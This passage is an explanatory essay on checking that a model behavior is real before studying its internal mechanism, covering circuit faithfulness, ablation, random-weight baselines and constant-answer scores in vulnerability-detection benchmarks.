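# Checking that a behavior is real before explaining its mechanism

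## What is a behavior, and why must it be shown before its mechanism?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its outputs. Training leaves a network with millions or billions of learned numbers, and in most cases nobody knows what procedure they carry out. Researchers in the field try to recover that procedure. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this work, which aims to explain how a model solves a whole class of problems, from earlier attempts to explain single decisions.

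That question assumes that the model does solve them. A *behavior* is a specified pattern in a model's outputs over a specified set of inputs, such as outputting "vulnerable" when given vulnerable code. A *mechanism* is the internal computation that produces a behavior. Inputs and outputs are enough to establish a behavior, but establishing a mechanism requires measurements inside the model.

### From text to logits

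A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Most current models are transformers, which turn each token into a long list of numbers and pass these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its result to a running total called the "residual stream".

Attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) do the computing. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, so a head at the last word can fetch a name from ten words earlier. An MLP works on each position separately and consists of neurons, units that each output a single number. A component's activations are the values it produces on a given input.

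After its last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. A fixed formula converts these logits into probabilities, so a token whose logit is *d* higher than another's is e^*d* times as probable. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that circuit researchers have studied more than most, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads.

### Circuits and the tools for finding them

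The components form the nodes of a graph, and the connections between them form its edges. A *circuit* is a subset of these nodes and edges that the researcher claims carries out a behavior.

*Ablation* removes a component's contribution to see what changes. Zero ablation sets the component's activations to zero, while mean ablation sets them to their average over some set of inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call mean ablation slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning inside a network. Later components may depend on the value that an earlier one usually supplies.

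*Activation patching* replaces an activation with one from another input. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" with one saved activation pasted over the original. If the answer moves from "Rome" toward "Paris", the pasted activation carried information about the landmark. Both prompts are in English and state where something is, so the experiment cannot detect components that handle only those shared properties. Heimersheim and Nanda also warn that patching supports no claims about the model beyond the prompts the researcher chose.

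A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. A probe can detect information that the model never uses, so Sharkey and colleagues would use probes only to suggest hypotheses for causal tests.

Once there is a candidate circuit, the usual test is *faithfulness*: how much of the full model's behavior remains when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, write it as

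f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is a measure of the behavior, usually the logit difference between two answers, N is the full model, C is the circuit, and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. A value of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole model on that measure. The standard of comparison is the model itself. A circuit can therefore be perfectly faithful to a model that is usually wrong, and if the full model does no better on m than the fully ablated one, the denominator is zero and the ratio has no meaning.

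### Three claims that need separate evidence

Suppose a model scores 90 percent on a vulnerability test, and a study concludes that the model can detect vulnerable code and that it does so using twenty particular neurons. The score is a measurement. The ability is an interpretation of the score, and it does not follow if the model could have reached 90 percent some other way. The claim about the neurons assumes the ability is real, because neurons cannot explain how a model does something it does not do.

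*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the workflow behind earlier circuit studies, which starts with the behavior. Researchers first observe a behavior that the network displays, build a dataset that reproduces it and choose a metric. They then divide the model into components and patch away those the behavior does not need. *MechRL* (2026), which trains software agents to find circuits, keeps the same order and automates only the search for the circuit. Such a tool would not detect an error in the choice of behavior.

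Mueller and colleagues say that a mechanistic analysis is meaningful only if the model can generally do the task well. They tested GPT-2 small on four-option questions about the color of an object, with the answer stated in the prompt. It produced the right letter 6 percent of the time. When they compared only the probabilities of the four letters, it was right 30 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. They report circuit scores for GPT-2 small on only one task, which is described below.

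The condition is probably a little too strict. A researcher may reasonably study why a model gets something wrong, or why it favors one letter, and the circuit for that would be as real as any other. The study has to establish that the regularity it names exists. Conmy and colleagues, like much of the literature, use "behavior" and "task" interchangeably, which makes it easy to overlook that a task has right answers, while a behavior is whatever the model regularly does.

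### A case where the behavior came first

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), the best-known circuit study, examines indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, not "John", the subject.

The researchers generated such sentences from 15 templates, one of which reads "Then, [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE]. [B] gave a [OBJECT] to [A]". They drew the names at random from 100 English first names, and the places and objects from short lists of common words. Before describing any circuit, they reported that the model gave the indirect object a higher probability than the subject in 99.3 percent of 100,000 examples. The average logit difference was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1.

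These numbers are meaningful because the wrong answer is also plausible. Both names are ordinary first names from the same list, both have already appeared in the sentence, and either would be grammatical. Choosing between them at random would score 50 percent. Repeating the most recent or most frequent name would give the subject every time and score zero. The templates also come in a version with the first two names swapped, so always choosing the first name, or always the second, is right in only one of the two orders and also falls far short of 99.3 percent.

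A model can score well on indirect object identification by giving the name that has occurred only once. Wang and colleagues then found that the model does roughly this, using a circuit of 26 attention heads that detects the repeated name, steers attention away from it and copies the other. When they mean-ablated the attention heads outside the circuit and left the MLPs intact, the model kept 87 percent of the logit difference. The score therefore established a narrower ability than the task's name suggests. To test this, they inserted a sentence that repeated the indirect object ("Mary had a good day"), and the model preferred the subject 23 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. When the extra sentence repeated the subject instead, the figure was 0.4 percent, so the added length did not cause the increase.

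The score also depends on what counts as a right answer. Wang and colleagues compared only the probabilities of the two names, although the indirect object received just 49 percent of the total probability on average. Mueller and colleagues, using their own IOI sentences, found that GPT-2 small was right every time when it had to choose between the two names and 92 percent of the time when it could generate any word. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, required the first generated word to be the right name, and the model scored 79.7 percent on 300 prompts. It failed on 42 of the 45 prompts where the object was "the keys" and on 19 of the other 255. "GPT-2 small can do IOI" is more or less true under all of these definitions, but an explanation of Wang and colleagues' 99.3 percent score doesn't necessarily explain the 79.7 percent score.

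### Vulnerability detection as the test case

IOI is an unusually clean task. Software vulnerability detection is closer to what people want models for, and much harder to check. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could exploit. This invented function in the programming language C has one:

```c
void greet(const char *name, size_t len)
{
    char buf[32];
    memcpy(buf, name, len);
    buf[len] = '\0';
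    puts(buf);
}
```

The function reserves 32 bytes of memory, copies a name of `len` bytes into them, adds an end marker and prints the result. If the name is 32 bytes or longer, the function writes past the end of the reserved memory, and an attacker who controls the name may be able to overwrite other data. The patched version refuses such names:

```c
void greet(const char *name, size_t len)
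{
    char buf[32];
    if (len >= sizeof(buf))
        return;
    memcpy(buf, name, len);
    buf[len] = '\0';
    puts(buf);
}
```

*Function-level vulnerability detection* means deciding whether a function contains a security flaw using only that function's text. Given a vulnerable function and a safe version of it, both containing `memcpy`, a model with this ability should flag only the vulnerable one. A rule that flags every function containing `memcpy` would flag both, but it might still score well on a dataset where vulnerable functions happen to copy memory more often than safe ones.

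If every other part of the program that calls `greet` already rejects long names, the first version does no harm, but a reader can't tell whether they do from that version alone. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) found in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* that this kind of dependence on outside code is normal in widely used datasets.

Researchers have studied this form of the problem extensively. Risse and colleagues collected 81 papers on machine learning for vulnerability detection, published in leading security and software engineering venues between 2020 and 2024, and found that 88 percent posed the problem at the level of single functions. The datasets BigVul and Devign each appeared in 36 of the papers. Risse and colleagues concluded that the high published scores gave no evidence that the techniques could identify vulnerabilities at the function level. Circuit studies of the same task have appeared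 since 2026. In the opening of one, *Dissecting the Black Box*, Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann (2026) assume that models can do the task and ask how they do it.

Wang and colleagues wrote their IOI sentences from templates, so they knew the right answers and could match the wrong answer to the right one. A vulnerability dataset usually consists of functions from real projects, with labels that its makers inferred from past fixes. Some labels are wrong, and vulnerable and safe functions may differ in length, vocabulary or source project. A vulnerability study therefore has to check every property that the IOI templates guaranteed.

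### Why a circuit can look like proof

There is a reasonable case for studying the mechanism first. A test score can't show whether a model recognizes the flaw or has picked up an incidental feature of the dataset, but looking inside the model might. Al Atiiq and colleagues give this as a reason for studying circuits. Ablation and patching are also experiments, because the researcher changes one thing and observes the effect, while a benchmark only records how often answers agree with labels. If removing a single layer eliminates the correct answers, it is natural to think that the layer was computing them.

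Internal evidence can improve a description of behavior. Knowledge of the circuit led Wang and colleagues to try sentences with both names repeated, though they concede that someone could have found such examples without it. But they established the model's weakness on these sentences only by running them and counting the answers.

Finding a circuit does not establish an ability, because an ablation can show that the output depends on a component without showing that the output depends on the presence of a flaw. Suppose a model says "vulnerable" to every function it receives. Some set of components raises the logit of that word, and removing them would turn the model's correct answers on vulnerable code into wrong ones. The same experiment on a genuine detector would give the same result if it used only vulnerable code. Telling the two apart requires a behavioral check of the model's answers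 on safe code.

Internal evidence is not always more reliable, either. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that probes and even causal analyses can yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The audit by Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi shows the same weakness in a trained model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many separate features, and found a feature labeled "cryptographic keys" that was nearly inactive on successful prompts and strongly active on failed ones. This suggested that the phrase "the keys" activated the wrong concept and caused the failures. If so, removing the feature should have raised accuracy on those prompts, but accuracy fell from 6.7 to 4.4 percent. They then regenerated the prompts with five random seeds. The failure rate on "the keys" stayed between 75 and 93 percent,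 but the feature ranked first in only one of the five runs.

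## What do circuit methods report when there is no real behavior?

Most circuit methods score every component of a network and keep the ones with the highest scores. Some component always has the highest score, so the method returns a circuit even if the model can't do the task. The metrics researchers use to check a circuit can also look good in that case.

### Faithfulness when the gap is small

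The faithfulness ratio f is divided by m(N) − m(∅), the gap between the intact model's score and the fully ablated model's score. This puts circuits for different tasks on one scale, but a reader who sees only f can't tell whether the gap was large or close to zero.

This matters because every measured score contains some noise. If the logit difference has a standard deviation of 2 across test items, its average over 400 items has a standard error of 2/√400 = 0.1. Suppose the numerator is uncertain by 0.1 and a circuit truly recovers 80 percent of the gap. One model has a gap of 3.5, close to the logit difference of 3.56 that Wang and colleagues reported for IOI, and another has a gap of 0.05.

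| | Gap of 3.5 | Gap of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| True numerator | 2.80 | 0.04 |
| True faithfulness | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Faithfulness if the numerator is 0.1 too high | 0.83 | 2.80 |
| Faithfulness if the numerator is 0.1 too low | 0.77 | −1.20 |

In the second model, a circuit that recovers nothing scores above 0.8 whenever noise adds more than 0.04 to the numerator. With normally distributed noise, this happens 34 percent of the time, and a researcher who tries ten such circuits, each with independent noise, has a 99 percent chance of finding at least one that scores above 0.8. In the first model, the noise would have to reach 28 standard errors to produce such a score. The denominator is also noisy, so a true gap of 0.05 can easily be measured as −0.05, which reverses the sign of every score.

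Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem with a similar ratio in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on language models, some of which had random weights. They then measured how much a model's prediction error rises when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the real activations, and divided this by the rise when zeros replace them. They note that the ratio makes sense only for trained models, because a model with random weights predicts very badly even with its own activations.

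A large gap doesn't guarantee a real behavior either. Suppose the model that says "vulnerable" to every function always gives that word a logit 3 points higher than "safe". On a test set of only vulnerable code, its gap is about 3, and a circuit for this fixed preference can have a faithfulness close to 1. On a balanced test set, where m is the logit of the right answer minus that of the wrong one, the model scores +3 on vulnerable code and −3 on safe code, so the average is zero and the gap disappears. Mueller and colleagues compute faithfulness at ten circuit sizes and combine the results to avoid relying on a single size, but they still divide by the same gap.

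Even when the behavior is real and the gap is large, the score can pick the wrong circuit. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits that four automated methods had found for tasks such as IOI. They scored faithfulness by how close the circuit's output probabilities were to the full model's, without dividing by a gap. In 13.2 to 24.4 percent of the pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the higher faithfulness reproduced the model's behavior less well on new prompts. Part of the cause of these reversals is that ablating the rest of the network changes the inputs to the components that remain. When they restored some of the original signals, 96 of 100 selected reversals went away. Their standard for the better circuit also comes from a network with most of its connections patched, so it isn't a perfect reference,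 but the disagreement is large enough to matter when choosing between circuits on this score.

### Keeping only the inputs the model got right

A researcher who wants to know how a model gets something right may study only the inputs it answered correctly. This is harmless if the model is nearly always right, but if the model is guessing, keeping only its correct guesses makes it appear to have an ability it lacks.

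Suppose a classifier answers "vulnerable" when a function's text has an odd number of characters and "safe" when the number is even. It always gives the same answer to the same function, but its answers are no more accurate than coin flips. On 400 functions, half of them vulnerable, it will get about 200 right, give or take 10, with roughly 100 from each class. If a researcher keeps only the functions it got right, its accuracy on them will be 100 percent, as it would be for any classifier.

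Now the researcher ablates a component. One ablation might give each function a new random answer, and another might make every answer "safe".

| | Kept, vulnerable | Kept, safe | All 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before ablation | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Ablation reshuffles the answers | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Ablation makes every answer "safe" | 0% | 100% | 50% |

The classifier only counts characters, and its accuracy on all 400 functions never changes. Even so, the second row seems to show a component that the model needs for the task. The third row looks even more convincing, because removing the component destroys performance on vulnerable code and leaves performance on safe code unchanged, as one would expect of a vulnerability detector.

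Testing only on inputs the model answered correctly exaggerates the damage from removing a component, and the exaggeration is larger for less accurate models. Suppose a model has accuracy *a* on a two-way question, and removing a component flips a share *q* of its answers, right and wrong alike. On the inputs it answered correctly, accuracy falls by *q*. On all inputs, accuracy goes from *a* to a(1 − q) + (1 − a)q, a fall of q(2a − 1). At 99.3 percent accuracy, the IOI figure, 2a − 1 is 0.986, so the two falls are almost equal. At 60 percent it is 0.2, so the filtered result exaggerates the damage fivefold. At 50 percent, accuracy on all inputs doesn't fall at all, but the filtered result still shows a fall of *q*.

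Filtering is therefore legitimate when accuracy is nearly perfect and the study reports the score on all inputs. With a weaker model, the researcher should run the same ablation on the discarded inputs. If performance on them improves as much as it drops on the kept inputs, the component affects which answer the model gives, regardless of whether it is right.

### The mistakes that circuits leave out

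A model's mistakes are part of its behavior, even when it is 99 percent accurate. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested whether circuits reproduce those mistakes. GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name on 884 of their 100,000 IOI test prompts. They ran several circuits with the rest of the model mean-ablated and counted how often each circuit chose the same name as the full model, separately for prompts the model got right and prompts it got wrong.

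The circuits matched 97.3 to 99.5 percent of the model's correct answers but only 11.4 to 41.7 percent of its errors. The 26-head circuit from Wang and colleagues had a faithfulness of 0.956 but reproduced only 15.2 percent of the errors. Because there were only two names to choose from, the circuit gave the correct answer on the rest. A high average can hide this, since a rule that always named the indirect object would agree with GPT-2 small on 99.1 percent of these prompts without reproducing any of its errors.

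A circuit also missed many errors on a task where they were much more common than in IOI, so rarity may not be the only reason the IOI circuits missed them. Zhang and colleagues tested Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model, on school science questions. The model gave wrong answers on 38.4 percent of the examples used to find the circuit. A circuit with 1 percent of the connections kept 80.3 percent of the correct answers and 54.4 percent of the wrong ones. In a separate IOI test, they gave errors half the total weight in the search for a circuit. Agreement on errors rose from 9.3 to 37.0 percent, while agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7 to 91.0 percent.

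Another possible reason is that models tend to err on close calls, where any disturbance can flip the answer. This explains some of the difference. On the harder science questions, one circuit from Llama-3.1 8B preserved 80.0 percent of all correct answers but only 46.7 percent of those that were as close as the errors, and it reproduced 54.9 percent of the errors. For IOI, matching right and wrong answers for closeness still left a difference in every case.

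The original IOI circuit explains GPT-2 small's correct answers well but leaves out the causes of many of its errors. When Zhang and colleagues added 63 combinations of attention head and word position to the 26-head circuit, it reproduced 75.1 percent of the errors in a new test set, up from 14.2 percent. Agreement on correct answers dropped by only 0.41 points. Random additions with the same structure reproduced at most 41.3 percent of the errors. Some of the added heads carried information about the object in the sentence, and replacing that information with its value for "snack" restored the right name in 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors.

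A circuit that matches only a model's correct answers would leave its mistakes unexplained. On indirect object identification (IOI), the model makes mistakes on fewer than one prompt in a hundred, but a vulnerability detector that is right 60 percent of the time makes them on 40 percent of its inputs.

### Twenty neurons from shuffled labels

A common way to look for the neurons behind a distinction is to compare each neuron's average activation on the two classes and keep, say, the twenty with the largest differences. This method returns twenty neurons even if the labels are meaningless.

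Suppose we shuffle the labels of 400 functions, so that a random 200 count as "vulnerable", and scale each neuron's activations to a standard deviation of 1. The difference between a neuron's two class averages then has a standard error of √(1/200 + 1/200) = 0.1. GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons. If their differences follow a normal distribution around zero, about twenty will be more than 3.46 standard errors from zero. When the neurons are ranked by the size of this difference, the twentieth will show a difference of about 0.35 and the first about 0.42. Tested alone, each of the twenty would have a p-value below 0.001, meaning that chance would produce a difference this large less than once in a thousand tries.

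The neurons look even more convincing when their activations are added together, with signs reversed where necessary. The average difference per neuron is about 0.37, so the sum separates the classes by 20 × 0.37 = 7.4, while its spread within each class is about √20 ≈ 4.5. A threshold halfway between the classes gets about 80 percent of the shuffled labels right, but it would get only 50 percent right on new functions. Real neurons are correlated, which changes these figures but doesn't prevent the problem.

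The remedy is to repeat the whole selection many times with shuffled labels and check whether the real top twenty neurons have larger differences than the top twenty from the shuffled runs. If they do, the neurons are related to the labels, though possibly through something like the length of the function. Ablation also needs a comparison, because removing any twenty active neurons can change a model's answers. Ablating twenty random neurons with similar activity would show how much change to expect.

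In a famous neuroscience example of the same mistake, researchers in 2009 put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the exercise with BERT, an older language model, after replacing all its weights with random ones. It feeds the randomized model 300 sentences from film reviews and looks for correlations between the main directions of variation in each layer and whether the review was positive. Several correlations passed the usual threshold of p < 0.05, though the paper acknowledges that a standard correction would probably remove them.

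### Networks with random weights

Corrections for multiple testing don't help when a correlation is real but training had nothing to do with it. A network with random weights still produces different activations for "wonderful" and "terrible", so a probe can learn to tell good reviews from bad ones even though the network has learned nothing.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore proposes running the same analysis on many randomized copies of the network. If B is the number of copies, the p-value is

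p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the trained network) / (B + 1)

With 100 copies, the smallest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01. The paper tries this on BERT with 1,000 film-review sentences. Probes on every layer of the trained model beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none significantly beat the randomized copies, although those on later layers came closer. When the probes predicted parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only those on the middle layers significantly beat the copies.

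Some results pass the test. In Pythia-160m, a small open language model, a probe could predict places' locations from their names. The model's word embeddings, the lists of numbers it assigns to tokens before the first layer, already accounted for about 45 percent of the variation in the coordinates. Passing them through randomized layers reduced this to about 38 percent, and the trained model's final layers did significantly better than the randomized ones. So training had added something, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest. When a probe fails the test, it gives no evidence that the network's layers computed the information, though the information may still be present.

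Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. Heap and colleagues trained them on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on the same models before training, and on copies whose weights had been replaced with random numbers of the same average size and spread. They scored each feature by having a language model describe what activated it and then use that description to pick out text where the feature was active. The scores were often about as high for the random networks as for the trained ones. They fell to near chance when the researchers replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise every time the token appeared. Consistent input tokens therefore seem to be enough to produce features that are easy to describe.

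Features in the random networks tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens in every layer, while the later layers of the trained networks had features that responded to a wider range of tokens. The scores also separated trained from random networks better in the smallest models than in the largest. Heap and colleagues therefore don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models. Their result concerns the average description score, which can't show on its own that a feature belongs to a learned computation.

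A newer test, in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), kept the language model trained but restricted either the autoencoder's encoder or its decoder to random values. The encoder determines when each feature is active, and the decoder gives each feature a direction among the activations. The paper reports that these partly random autoencoders scored nearly the same as fully trained ones: 0.87 against 0.90 on how well descriptions fit the features, 0.69 against 0.72 on predicting a concept from a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing facts in the model.

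The baselines were less random than these figures suggest. The strongest baseline overall let each direction move during training as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or above. Such a direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 with a meaningful feature at right angles to the starting point, which leaves room for a good deal of learning. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely, the editing score was between 0.57 and 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for full training. Freezing affected single-feature prediction much less, and both versions scored 0.70 at one setting. The autoencoders had 73,728 features, and among that many random directions some will happen to line up with almost any concept, so picking the feature with the largest difference in class averages will find one.

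Methods that intervene on the network can fail in the same way. An interchange intervention tests whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. The researcher identifies the activations that are supposed to hold one of the algorithm's variables, replaces them with their values from another input, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Finding those activations usually involves training a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, and in most studies the map is linear. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) allowed more complex maps, and an IOI algorithm then predicted the effects of interventions on language models with random weights with 100 percent accuracy. The paper also proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, a suitable map exists between any network and any algorithm. A flexible enough map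 can do the computation itself, even if the network doesn't. The paper says that linear maps avoid this problem, so the result doesn't undermine most existing studies, but a perfect score is weak evidence unless we know what kind of map produced it.

A randomized network is also a limited control for something like vulnerability detection. A model trained on code has learned a lot about code, so its activations will differ from a random network's in many ways, even if it answers "vulnerable" to everything. Beating a random network shows that training mattered, but finding out whether the model can detect vulnerabilities still requires checking its answers.

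### How much circuits vary

If a circuit describes how a model does something, searching again with slightly different data should find roughly the same circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested this on IOI and two other standard tasks, one of which was subject-verb agreement. They drew 100 new datasets from the original by sampling with replacement and searched for a circuit using each. They also reworded prompts and changed the search settings. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits with 100 connections each, 50 of them shared, have an index of 50/150, or 0.33.

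Small changes often led to very different circuits, and no method was consistently more stable than the others. Much of the variation existed before any circuit search began. When Méloux and colleagues computed the exact effect of every connection in GPT-2 small on individual IOI prompts, the effects varied widely from one prompt to the next. Faster approximate methods added more noise, and choosing which connections to keep could turn small differences in scores into large differences between circuits. Méloux and colleagues recommend that studies routinely resample their data and report how stable the circuit is.

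Some disagreement between circuits is unavoidable, because networks often do the same thing in more than one way. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. Two components, A and B, each copy an input that is either 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. If A is set to zero, the output is still correct because of B, and vice versa. A circuit with only A and a circuit with only B are therefore both perfectly faithful, even though they share no components. So an unstable circuit doesn't prove that the behavior is missing.

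Comparing a circuit with random ones offers some protection against an arbitrary result. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) tested six known circuits this way and against three strict standards. These require that a circuit does the task as well as the full model, that removing it removes everything relevant to the task, and that it has no unnecessary connections. Two circuits that researchers had built into models met all three standards. The IOI circuit met none, but Shi and colleagues found that it and the other discovered circuits were still far from random. A circuit found in a model that answers "vulnerable" to everything could also pass the comparison with random circuits, since some of the model's components will matter much more than others for producing that word.

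## What score can a model get by always giving the same answer?

A model that answers "vulnerable" for every function detects nothing, but it can still score well. Its score depends on the metric and on how many of the test functions are vulnerable. If all of them are, the score is perfect. Researchers should therefore calculate the score for a constant answer before they treat a model's result as evidence of an ability.

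### Four counts

Comparing a model's answers with the labels gives four counts, which together make up the confusion matrix. Here "vulnerable" is the positive class.

| | Model answers "vulnerable" | Model answers "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Function is vulnerable | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN) |
| Function is safe | False positive (FP) | True negative (TN) |

*Prevalence*, p, is the share of the dataset's N functions that are vulnerable, (TP + FN)/N. A model has an *answer bias* if it tends to give the same answer regardless of the input. The share of functions it labels vulnerable, (TP + FP)/N, helps reveal this bias.

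Recall is the share of vulnerable functions that the model flags, and the true negative rate is the share of safe functions that it leaves alone. Precision is the share of its flags that are right. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the true negative rate. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between answers and labels, which runs from −1 to 1:

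MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, requires a numerical score for each function. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen vulnerable function scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting as half.

| Metric | Formula | Always "vulnerable" | Always "safe" | Coin flip (average) |
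|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | TP/(TP + FN) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| True negative rate | TN/(TN + FP) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Precision | TP/(TP + FP) | p | undefined | p |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN)/N | p | 1 − p | 0.5 |
| F1 | 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN) | 2p/(1 + p) | 0 | 2p/(1 + 2p) |
| Balanced accuracy | (recall + true negative rate)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| MCC | above | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC | above | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

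If a model always gives the same answer, the formula for the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) gives 0/0. In *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, Chicco and Jurman (2020) justify setting the MCC to 0 in this case by replacing the empty cells of the confusion matrix with a tiny number and letting that number shrink toward 0.

### Why F1 has a high floor

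If a model calls all N functions vulnerable, it has pN true positives, (1 − p)N false positives and no false negatives. Therefore

F1 = 2pN / (2pN + (1 − p)N) = 2p / (1 + p)

On a balanced test set, where p is 0.5, always answering "vulnerable" gives an F1 of 66.7 percent, while a coin flip gives only 50 percent. In general, calling a random share q of the functions vulnerable gives precision p and recall q, so F1 is about 2pq/(p + q), which rises with q. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves that a classifier with no information gets its best expected F1 by calling everything positive. A model with an F1 of 60 percent on a balanced set therefore does better than a coin flip but worse than always answering "vulnerable".

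This happens because true negatives don't enter the formula, so a model loses little by getting every safe function wrong. If "safe" were the positive class, the same answers would score zero.

The extreme case is a test set with no safe functions. *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (Lira, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models on vulnerable functions only. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest F1, 99.3 percent, by flagging 402 of 408 functions. Always answering "vulnerable" would have scored 100 percent. Lira and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure false alarms and that their results don't carry over to balanced data.

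The check of the models' explanations is better evidence. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the right type, location and cause of the flaw in 243 of 251 cases, which a model that always gives the same answer could not do. But without safe functions in the test, nobody can tell how often Claude Haiku 4.5 would convincingly describe a flaw that isn't there.

### High accuracy on rare vulnerabilities

Most real code is safe, so a model can score well on realistic data by always answering "safe". *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) introduced PrimeVul, a dataset of C and C++ functions from open-source projects. Its test split has 695 vulnerable and 25,216 safe functions, so a model that always answers "safe" is right 97.3 percent of the time.

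Ding and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) five models on labeled functions, separately on BigVul and PrimeVul. The ten resulting accuracies on the PrimeVul test split ranged from 96.65 to 97.27 percent, so none of the models beat the constant answer. They warn that accuracy is the wrong metric here for this reason.

Accuracy also ranks the models in the wrong order. UniXcoder, a model with 125 million parameters, had the highest accuracy, 97.27 percent, after training on BigVul, but its F1 was 1.94 percent. The UniXcoder trained on PrimeVul had a lower accuracy, 96.86 percent, but a higher F1, 21.43 percent. For each model, these two scores and the size of each class are enough to calculate an approximate confusion matrix.

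| | Always "safe" | UniXcoder trained on BigVul | UniXcoder trained on PrimeVul | Always "vulnerable" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable functions flagged, of 695 | 0 | 7 | 111 | 695 |
| Safe functions flagged, of 25,216 | 0 | 19 | 230 | 25,216 |
| Accuracy | 97.3% | 97.3% | 96.9% | 2.7% |
| F1 | 0% | 1.9% | 21.4% | 5.2% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50.0% | 50.5% | 57.5% | 50.0% |
| MCC | 0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0 |

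Training on PrimeVul raised the number of vulnerable functions found from 7 to 111 but lowered accuracy. F1 can also mislead, because the BigVul version scores below the 5.2 percent that a model would get by always answering "vulnerable", even though about a quarter of the functions it flagged were vulnerable, roughly ten times the prevalence. Its flags gave some information about which functions were vulnerable, but it flagged very few.

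*From Lab to Reality* (Lu and Lagaisse, 2025) includes one vulnerability detector that almost always answered "safe" and another that almost always answered "vulnerable". The first, VulBERTa, was trained and tested on BigVul, where it had an accuracy of 94.39 percent and an F1 of 0.19 percent. Only 6 percent of the BigVul functions were vulnerable, so always answering "safe" would have been about as accurate. The second, LineVul, was trained on the Devign dataset. Lu and Lagaisse tested it on 13,326 recent functions from Linux and Chromium, 263 of them vulnerable. It flagged all 263, along with all except about 190 of the 13,063 safe functions. Its F1 was 3.93 percent, compared with 3.87 percent for always answering "vulnerable".

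Prompted models can also score close to this floor. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics*, Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues (2025) report an F1 on PrimeVul of 5.31 percent for GPT-4o and 4.42 percent for random guessing. They also report an area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) of 2.33 percent for random guessing, which is approximately the prevalence. (Ding and colleagues' split has a prevalence of 2.68 percent; Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues used a slightly smaller version of PrimeVul.) At a prevalence of 2.33 percent, the formula for a coin flip gives an F1 of 2 × 0.0233/(1 + 2 × 0.0233), or 4.45 percent, close to the reported score. Always answering "vulnerable" would give 4.55 percent.

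GPT-4o therefore scored less than one point above a constant answer. Its 90 percent interval, 5.31 ± 0.35, excludes the constant answer's score, so the model may have had a little information about the labels. The fine-tuned UniXcoder reached 20.69 percent in the same study, so much higher scores were possible on this data. All of these PrimeVul results are for models from 2024 or earlier and don't show how well current models do.

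### What a balanced test set does not fix

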